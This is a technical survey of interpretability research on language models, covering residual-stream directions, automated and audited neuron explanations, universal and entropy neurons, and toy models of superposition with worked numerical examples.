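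Most concepts that should be separable had nearly perpendicular directions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports near-perpendicular directions practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't appear. The steering results don't have this problem. However, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs concepts with two values and pairs of single-token words. Park and colleagues also did not apply it to the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

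### When an edit misleads

An edit can change the output even if the model never uses the concept at the edited location. Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on all normal text, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher tests the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) by replacing a false statement's component along v with a true statement's, which changes the false statement from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes, and v looks like the model's truth direction.

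Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. The edit works through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't use on normal inputs. Swapping the entire vector instead of the part along v exposes the problem in this example, because (−1, 0) then becomes (1, 0) and the output stays the same. Marks and Tegmark had started with whole-vector swaps, which gives some protection, but a direction found afterwards could still have dormant parts.

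### Concepts that need more than one direction

Other concepts may not fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are equally spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Moving forward one day therefore requires a rotation instead of adding a fixed vector.

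A linear probe can still pick out each day, because each point on the circle is the furthest in its own direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of vision models, makes the general point that a flat boundary may separate a concept's values even when no consistent direction changes one value into another. High probe accuracy therefore does not rule out a curved representation, and only an edit or a closer look at the geometry can show whether such a direction exists. The days of the week still occupy a small, fixed part of the stream, in this case a plane, so the finding calls for a broader notion of direction and does not support reading single coordinates.

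### Directions picked out by what reads them

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) singles out one direction in the residual stream, whose coordinates may be arbitrary. This "prediction direction" is the unembedding vector of the token that the model is about to predict. If that token is "Paris", the prediction direction is the row for "Paris" in the unembedding matrix, and it changes when the prediction does.

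Guda removed this direction from the stream vectors of 18 models and sorted the remaining directions by how much they varied between prompts. He then applied a fixed random rotation within one group of directions at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the model. Rotating the group that varied most changed the text at about the first token on average. Rotating the next group left several tokens intact, and rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace had no effect until about the 23rd token. Guda also found that the prediction direction lies at 84° to 87° from the main axes of variation, which he considers striking.

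Two random directions in a space this large usually lie within two degrees of a right angle, so the angles are not very surprising. The scrambling results show that the directions that vary most between prompts matter most for the next few tokens. These results are weaker evidence that the prediction direction itself has a special role, because the random subspace differed from the first group both in how much it varied and in its relation to the prediction.

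Even if Guda is right, his claim is compatible with the rotation argument. Rotating the model turns the unembedding row for "Paris" along with the stream, so the direction that the unembedding reads for "Paris" corresponds between the original and rotated models, although their 700th coordinates represent unrelated things. The same holds for Nanda and colleagues' "mine" direction and for any other direction that researchers identify by what writes it, what reads it or what happens when they change it. The few coordinates with extreme values that Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 are different because those particular positions in the stored list are special.

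## What researchers found by inspecting neurons in language models

Researchers must search for directions in the residual stream, but the neurons of an MLP layer are already identified, one for each coordinate that the nonlinearity acts on. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues could not explain what most of these neurons did. Several groups have since examined neurons in ordinary trained models, in some cases every neuron, and counted how many were interpretable. Their figures range from a fraction of a percent to a quarter, mostly because each group used a different test.

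Much of this work starts from a 2021 proposal by Geva and colleagues that an MLP layer works as a key-value memory. As Ferrando and colleagues explain it, a neuron's input weights are the key, which detects a pattern, and its output weights are the value, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Geva and colleagues thought that keys match patterns in the training text and that values favour particular next tokens. In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported that some neurons in BERT, which they named knowledge neurons, store facts such as a country's capital.

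### Describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. They recorded each neuron's activations on 60,000 short excerpts of text and then took three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activations marked, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
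2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some text, and guesses the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The team called this simulation.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the guessed and the actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In its post "Language models can explain neurons in language models", OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It found most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting, though team members came across less obvious ones, including neurons for similes and a neuron for breaks in a pattern. Explanations improved when GPT-4 revised them in light of possible counterexamples, but people still wrote better ones, and the method did worse on larger models.

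A simulation can also score high while missing tokens that activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulated activations are 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The simulation missed one of the two tokens that activated the neuron, but the score is still 0.97 because large values dominate the correlation.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored 0.8 or more. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each explanation, and on average 64% of them activated the neuron when they appeared in sentences. Of the phrases that activated the neuron, only 50% on average fit the explanation. For instance, a neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

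Huang and colleagues traced the gap to how Bills and colleagues chose the text for scoring. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is half wrong, but the score can drop only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

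The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero, so a neuron that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to many others does badly on it. I don't think this excuses the explanations' poor results, because weak activations also add to the residual stream.

Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on a group of 16 neurons whose explanations resembled the one under test. It predicted which phrases fit the explanation with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two kinds of accuracy above) of 0.73. A probe on 16 neurons picked at random from a layer scored 0.69. Neurons that nobody had linked to the concept therefore carried most of the information, as we would expect if a layer spreads properties over many neurons.

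### Starting from the property

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked which neurons carry a given property, rather than what a given neuron does. They tested more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupations of famous people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The team used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron is nearly enough to detect the property. If accuracy rises only as k grows, the property is spread over several neurons. Choosing the neurons is hard because there are about 10¹⁶ ways to pick five from a layer of 4,096. The team therefore first discarded neurons whose average activation hardly differed between texts with and without the property. For small k, they then used an algorithm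 that can find the provably best set among the remaining neurons.

In the early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated words and phrases, and only combinations of them picked out a particular phrase such as "social security". An invented case shows how this can work:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
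| prime minister | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hard drive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red wine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron alone detects "social security" poorly, but a probe that requires their activations to sum to more than 2 finds it every time. Gurnee and colleagues concluded from this and the neurons' weights that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers relies on superposition much more than the rest.

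The middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to a single property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. This is hard to confirm because a probe's success depends on the texts it has to tell apart. A neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron if the data set contrasts politicians' names with random words, and so will a neuron for anything political if the data set contrasts politicians with other people. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one property.

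Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average. As models grew, some properties gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer properties, and many didn't change. The study doesn't show what share of neurons is interpretable, because the search covered only neurons that matched a chosen list of properties.

### Dead neurons, token detectors and position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active, and the team recorded only whether each neuron was active.

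In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero through more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons may be useless, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Nearly all of them were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggested that early layers mostly handle words and short phrases, which are few enough that a large model can give many of them their own neurons, while later layers handle meanings, which are too numerous for that.

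They supported this by looking for token detectors. To count as one, a neuron had to meet two conditions:

- A set of at most five tokens accounts for at least 95% of its activations.
- Each of those tokens activates it at least 95% of the time, whatever the preceding text.

The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered more than 10,000 tokens. Each detector's tokens were usually variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

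The output weights of these neurons were more surprising. The "weather" neuron raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", as the key-value account predicts, but it also lowers the logit of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors write in a direction that points away from their own tokens. This makes sense for a model that begins with a vector for the current word and has to end with a prediction of the next one. It also fits what Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021, that some neurons clear information out of the stream.

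These results may be compatible with those of Gurnee and colleagues, who found many neurons in the early layers that mix unrelated phrases. The 5,351 neurons are only about 0.2% of the roughly 2.4 million in the largest OPT model, so many of the others could still mix phrases. The OPT models also have a different nonlinearity, and the largest is nearly ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the other study.

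Voita and colleagues found other neurons whose activity depended on a token's position in the text. To identify them, they computed how much knowing the position reveals about whether the neuron is active. If f_p is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, f is the overall fraction and T is the number of positions, this mutual information is

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

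A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second has f = 0.5, and every term equals log 2, so I is about 0.69. For a neuron that is active 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second, I is only about 0.02, below the team's cut-off of 0.05.

In the smallest OPT model, ten position-sensitive neurons in the second layer switched on and off at regular intervals. Their patterns were offset from one another, so together they covered every position. The larger models had no neurons this regular and relied on ones with less distinct position patterns. Neurons that respond to position regardless of the words do not fit the idea that keys match patterns in text, and their output weights did not seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens. Voita and colleagues therefore doubted that the key-value account fully explains what MLP layers do.

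The 350-million-parameter OPT model was an exception to the general pattern. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons weren't tied to a few tokens each. Unlike the other models, it normalises the stream after each layer instead of before. Voita and colleagues took this as a sign that a seemingly minor design choice can affect how easy neurons are to interpret.

### Neurons that reappear in separately trained models

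If a neuron represents something useful, a second model of the same design might develop a similar one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models. Models of the same size differed only in their random initial weights. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through each model and, for each neuron, looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models of that size.

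A high correlation alone proves little, because a search through tens of thousands of candidates will always turn up something fairly similar. The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximates a rotation and replaces the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with any real neuron minus its highest correlation with any mixture, averaged over the four models. If the highest correlations average 0.80 for neurons and 0.25 for mixtures, the excess is 0.55. The team called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and said this threshold had no principled basis.

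Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one copy of GPT-2 medium were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.2%, in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter and to words beginning with it, and others to a comma in the previous token or to medical text. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas the inputs of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, as we would expect from adding up many unrelated influences.

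This test favours neurons that correspond to one feature each. If two copies of a model represent the same hundred features but mix them differently across their neurons, no neuron in one will match any neuron in the other. A low share of universal neurons therefore suggests that most individual neurons reflect chance details of one training run, though the models may still have learned the same features.

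*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) offers some evidence that the universal neurons matter. It followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of the universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them (removing their contribution) significantly increased the models' prediction error. However, Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing neurons with large weights would probably hurt a model whether or not they were universal.

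Researchers have also classified neurons by their effect on the output. In the later layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns, and others, usually in even later layers, that lower it. One neuron lowered the probability of every number between 1700 and 2050, which in practice are mostly years.

A few neurons seemed to favour no tokens at all. They changed the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and they did it through the normalisation just before the unembedding. Suppose that the final stream vector is (3, 4, 0) and that the unembedding reads only the first two coordinates. A neuron adds 12 along the third, which gives (3, 4, 12). Nothing that the unembedding reads has changed, but the vector's length has grown from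 5 to 13, so normalisation now shrinks the first two coordinates to 5/13 of their former size. The logits shrink by the same factor:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.44 |
| After | 1.54, 0.77, 0 | 60%, 28%, 13% | 0.93 |

Entropy neurons can make the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that these neurons write mostly into directions that the unembedding barely reads, and found them in several model families. An entropy neuron would be hard to describe from the texts that activate it, because it adjusts the model's confidence in whatever the model is about to predict.

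### Describing the neurons of a gated model

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the non-profit research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a version of the explain, simulate and score method that needs less compute. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so a neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and they described its positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, had its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive on text about the east.

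For each sign of each neuron's activation, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and the team kept the one with the highest score. This selection matters because the candidates varied widely. Five descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and only the best one mentioned word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or under 5 cents per neuron.

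On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average. A human expert, one of the paper's authors, spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and averaged 0.55. Bills and colleagues had averaged 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but not all of the improvement comes from better descriptions. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on descriptions like the ones it was scoring. When an ordinary prompted model replaced it, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The two groups also studied different models and used different texts and mixes of excerpts.

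Neurons that were hard for the expert to describe tended to be hard for the automatic method too, so the expert's low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, or to the difficulty of describing each one in a short phrase. When the team used the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Comparing what neurons read with what they write

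Gerstner and Schütze classified gated neurons without running any text through the model. A gated neuron has a gate vector and an input vector, which it reads, and an output vector, which it writes. They computed the cosine similarities between these vectors and treated any value between −0.5 and 0.5 as unrelated. This gives six classes:

| Output vector compared with input vector | Output lies along the gate vector, in either sense | Output is unrelated to the gate vector |
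|---|---|---|
| Same direction | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

The neuron from the first section has a gate vector corresponding to "the next word is a verb" and an input vector corresponding to *review*. If its output vector also lies along *review*, it is a conditional enrichment neuron, which strengthens *review* when the model predicts a verb and *review* is already a candidate. If its output vector pointed the opposite way, it would be a conditional depletion neuron and would weaken *review*.

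In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. This can't be chance, because random directions in a stream this large are nearly perpendicular and would practically never have a cosine beyond 0.5. More than 80% of these neurons did conditional enrichment. Across all 12 models Gerstner and Schütze examined, enrichment was common in the early-middle layers, and depletion became more common towards the end.

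The match between reading and writing was rarely exact, and in some neurons the small difference may serve a purpose. For example, a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes something close to it might be adding "Dublin". Many neurons also had perpendicular gate and input vectors that still seemed to represent the same concept. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Such a neuron is positively active only if both readings are positive, so it responds to a narrower range of stream vectors than it would if the two vectors were identical. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

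The classification covers every neuron in a model, but a class describes only the relation between a neuron's vectors. To find out what a particular neuron is about, Gerstner and Schütze had to compare its weights with the vocabulary and look at texts that activated it. They did this for a few neurons in late layers that they expected to be readable, and they acknowledge that one could call this cherry-picking.

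Findings about older models may not carry over to gated ones. In GPT-2, neurons that remove what they read are mostly in the earlier layers, and in OPT the token detectors that suppress their own tokens are also early. In the gated models, this removal happens mostly in late layers.

### Why the shares differ

| Study | Model | What a neuron had to do | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | OPT-66B | respond to a few specific tokens and almost nothing else | 0.2% |
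| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | have an explanation that scores at least 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 medium | have a close match in four other copies of the model | 1.3% |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small | have a close match in four other copies of the model | 4.2% |
| Gerstner and Schütze | Llama-3.2-3B | write along a direction that it reads | 25% |

The 25% in the last row covers neurons whose weights have a simple relation, and many of these neurons may respond to several unrelated things. The 0.2% in the first row covers only one narrow type and leaves out every neuron that responds cleanly to a topic, a grammatical form or a position. The shares can't be added up, since a neuron that responds to a single word could pass all the tests.

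The share of neurons that count as explained depends as much on the threshold as on the type of test. The cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.5 are conventions, and a lower one would admit more neurons that fit their descriptions less well. Choi and colleagues described every neuron and set no cut-off, so their share could be 100% or much smaller, depending on how well a description has to predict the activations. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, even the neurons that had passed at 0.8 were often active on text that did not fit their descriptions.

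All of the surveys found some neurons with clear and specific roles. In the studies that set a strict standard for what activates a neuron, those neurons were a small minority. I put more weight on these findings than on the percentages, which depend too much on the tests to estimate how many neurons represent exactly one thing.

### What top examples leave out

Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues based their descriptions on the texts that activated each neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that this method can mislead. The sentences that activated a BERT neuron most in one collection of text often shared an obvious theme, but those from another collection shared a different one. Any one collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a neuron that responds to something complicated can look simple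 within it. They found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so switching from neurons to directions doesn't avoid the problem.

A neuron can also be readable at its highest activations and nowhere else. Suppose that a neuron is active on 1,110 tokens in some sample of text:

| Activation | Tokens | French tokens among them | Average activation | Share of the neuron's total activation |
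|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 9% |
| 1 to 5 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 30% |
| Below 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |

Anybody who reads the top ten examples will call this a French neuron, although only 99 of the 1,110 tokens are French. The layer writes the neuron's output vector in proportion to its activation, so 91% of what the neuron adds to the stream comes from activations that nobody looked at. Choi and colleagues found that some of the behaviours they wanted to explain depended on neurons at moderate activations, which their descriptions might not cover. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper on crowdsourced evaluation, people who grade explanations also usually see only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes their verdicts unreliable.

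Even a perfect account of when a neuron is active would not explain what it does. In an example from OpenAI's post, a neuron is active on full stops, and later layers might use it to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. A neuron's output weights can help to identify its function, as they did for Voita and colleagues' token detectors, but only where the neuron acts on the logits directly.

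Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL carry the concepts named in their explanations. For a neuron with the explanation "years", they would give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value on a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer as if the prompt had named the other one. They found no evidence that the neurons carried these concepts. However, each test changed only one of the 6,400 neurons in a layer and left the others at their original values. The result is evidence against the model storing such a concept in a single neuron, but a neuron could still contribute a little to it alongside many others.

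Another gap is the lack of comparison with arbitrary directions, without which a study can't show whether neurons are any more readable. Of the surveys here, Gurnee and colleagues' in 2024 did the most to address this, by including random mixtures of neurons. A neuron that mixes several concepts might still pass such a comparison. de Varda and colleagues argue similarly that a coordinate of a model's hidden states may respond to several unrelated things and still favour some of them more than a random combination of coordinates would.

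Finally, researchers inspecting a neuron can't always tell whether it responds to a mixture of concepts or to a single unfamiliar one. OpenAI lists both as possible reasons for a poor explanation. The texture detectors that Olah and colleagues found in an image classifier could easily have been mistaken for a mixture before anyone understood their function.

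## Toy models that explain why neurons mix features

Most of the neurons in these surveys did not match a single property, even though the nonlinearity gives MLP activations a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explained how superposition could cause this. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The paper demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to check, using synthetic features.

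### Squeezing many features into few dimensions

The input to the toy network is a list x of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same column, adds a learned number b_i (the bias) and cuts off negative results. Training minimises

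L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i. The list x stands for the activations of an imagined larger network that has a separate neuron for every feature. Sparsity is meant to mimic the world, where most words don't refer to Martin Luther King, for instance.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of a linear version behaves like

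Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, grows when the features' directions overlap. The best linear solution represents the m most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

The ReLU makes some of the interference harmless. If feature i alone is active with value 1, the output for another feature j is ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j). With zero bias, this is correctly 0 whenever the dot product is negative, and a negative bias can also cancel a small positive dot product. Interference then causes errors mainly when several features are active together, which is rare if the features are sparse.

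With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the trained networks changed as follows:

| Share of feature values that are zero | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| None | the two most important features on perpendicular directions, the other three dropped |
| 80% | the four most important features as two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth dropped |
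| 90% | all five features, arranged as a pentagon |

Networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, or 80 and 20, behaved in much the same way. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. A feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a regular pentagon has D = 2/5. In the trained networks, the values of D clustered at such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The team thought this geometry might be partly specific to the toy model, but was more confident that superposition itself would generalise.

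### Working through the pentagon

Take five unit vectors in a plane, 72° apart, and a bias of −0.309 for every feature. The dot product is 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between vectors 144° apart. The bias is therefore just large enough to cancel what one active feature adds to its neighbours' readings. With every active feature at value 1, the network's outputs are:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
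|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network outputs it too weakly, at 0.69, but outputs no absent features. When two neighbouring features are active, it recovers both perfectly, because each adds 0.309 to the other's reading, which cancels the bias. When two features 144° apart are active, it outputs neither of them, but does output the feature between them, which is absent. No readout could fix this, because the vectors for features 1 and 3 add up to (0.19, 0.59), exactly the vector that feature 2 would produce alone at a value of 0.62.

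The trained networks partly corrected the low output for single features by making the feature vectors longer than 1. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature of value 1 would be reconstructed as 1. The network would still confuse the pair of features 1 and 3 with feature 2.

Whether the pentagon is worth its errors depends on how often features coincide. Suppose that all five are equally important and that each is either 0 or 1, independently of the others. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the other three. The expected squared error per input is then:

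| Chance that a feature is active | Inputs with two or more active features | Error of the pentagon | Error of storing two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.47 | 0.75 |

The pentagon has less than a third of the alternative's error for rare features and about twice its error for common ones.

### Why the arrangement changes suddenly

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop either feature or store both with W = [1, −1], which represents one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. Suppose again that each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, that the first has importance 1 and the second importance I, and that the network outputs 0 for a feature it has dropped.

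| Arrangement | Expected loss | With p = 0.05 and I = 1 | With p = 0.8 and I = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop the second feature | I p | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| drop the first feature | p | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| store both in opposite directions | (1 + I) p² | 0.005 | 1.28 |

Storing both features fails only when both are active, because they cancel (1 − 1 = 0) and the result looks like an empty input. If the features are equally important, storing both and dropping one give the same loss at p = 1/2, where p is the probability that each feature is active. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the losses are equal at p = 1/11, and above that the network should drop the second feature. The best arrangement switches at the point where the losses are equal, which is why Elhage and colleagues compare the change to a phase change such as melting.

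The networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" were trained over a grid of feature importances and sparsities, and the resulting regions matched a theoretical calculation. Tom McGrath of DeepMind replicated the experiment and solved the loss exactly for the case without biases. He found that some boundaries between regions are gradual, and that when both features are common and important, the network can store them in the same direction and confuse them.

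Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the two-feature case to show that a linear probe can score poorly even on a feature that the network stores along a direction. A ReLU readout recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rare, but a linear readout can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare they are.

### Adding neurons to the hidden layer

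Nothing so far involves neurons. The vector h passes through no nonlinearity of its own, so rotating W leaves WᵀW, and with it the network's output, unchanged. This toy network therefore resembles the residual stream. To model an MLP layer, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Now each coordinate of h is a neuron. The team used five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

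| Chance that a feature is active | What the five neurons represented |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | one feature each |
| 20% to 50% | three features with a neuron each, and three more sharing two neurons |
| 15% | two features with a neuron each, and five sharing three neurons |
| 12% | one feature with its own neuron, and six sharing four neurons |
| 5% to 8% | eight features sharing all five neurons |
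| 4% or less | all ten features, each on its own pair of neurons |

The last row uses all ten possible pairs of the five neurons. A researcher who inspected these neurons one by one would find that each responds to four unrelated features. Each feature would still lie along its own direction, involving just two neurons.

In this network the hidden ReLU only gets in the way, because rebuilding the input doesn't require it. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer a bias, training raised it until the neurons behaved linearly. So they turned to a task that needs the nonlinearity, which is to compute the absolute value of every feature. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one feature:

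|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A layer of 40 neurons can therefore handle 20 features without sharing neurons between them. The team gave such a layer 100 features. When every feature was always active, each neuron served a single feature. When features were active 1% of the time, many neurons still served one feature, usually an important one, while others were highly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

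Some neurons in these networks treated their features unequally. Here is an example with weights from the paper:

neuron = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), which adds ½ of its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2

If x₁ = 1, the activation is 2. Output 1 correctly gets 1, but output 2 gets 4 when it should get 0. If x₂ = −1, the activation is only ½. Output 2 correctly gets 1, and output 1 gets ¼ when it should get 0. The unequal weights keep the error in output 1 small but make the error in output 2 large. Another neuron corrects this large error by pushing output 2 far below zero whenever x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative value into 0.

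This neuron's strongest activations come from x₁, and some of its weaker ones come from x₂. Elhage and colleagues see this as a hint about why a neuron's top-activating examples can be misleading in real language models.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, reached similar conclusions with a different network. They worked mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and their network uses neurons that square their input to compute a weighted sum of squared features. They treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. Each feature gets a share between 0 and 1, and training should spend the budget so that a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that has a partial share. In their network a feature of importance v gets

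- a whole dimension if v > λ,
- part of a dimension if 2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ,
- nothing if v is smaller still.

Here λ takes the value at which the shares add up to the budget, and k is the kurtosis, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally extreme. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are x and −x equally often, then k = 1/p. At p = 0.05, k is 20, and features with importance between 0.105λ and λ share dimensions. At p = 0.5, k is 2, and no features share dimensions, which is the case whenever k is 3 or less.

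In the networks with a hidden ReLU, the privileged basis creates an incentive to align features with neurons that is strong enough to give common or very important features their own neurons. When features are rare, representing additional features lowers the loss more than alignment does, which outweighs this incentive.

### How many features could a layer hold?

A space of m dimensions has room for a number of nearly perpendicular directions that grows exponentially with m. People sometimes conclude that a layer can store an exponential number of features. This is misleading because the layer also has to tell apart whatever combinations of features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Up to a constant factor, storing n features that are each active with probability p requires

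m ≥ n p log(1/p)

Ignoring a constant factor, each dimension can hold about 22 features that are active 1% of the time, or about 145 that are active 0.1% of the time. At a fixed activation rate, the number of features grows in proportion to the width. This bound assumes that any recovery method can be used. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of features active at once, while more powerful methods need a width roughly proportional to that number.

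### From toy networks to language models

Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere replicated the core results, so there is little doubt that the toy networks behave as described. Redwood also found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. It is harder to establish whether a real MLP layer is in the same situation. In the toy networks, the researchers chose the features and how often each occurred, and made them occur independently. In a language model, none of this is known in advance. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, superposition requires that feature directions overlap and that the features' values can be recovered. Testing for this in a trained network requires first estimating both the features and their directions.

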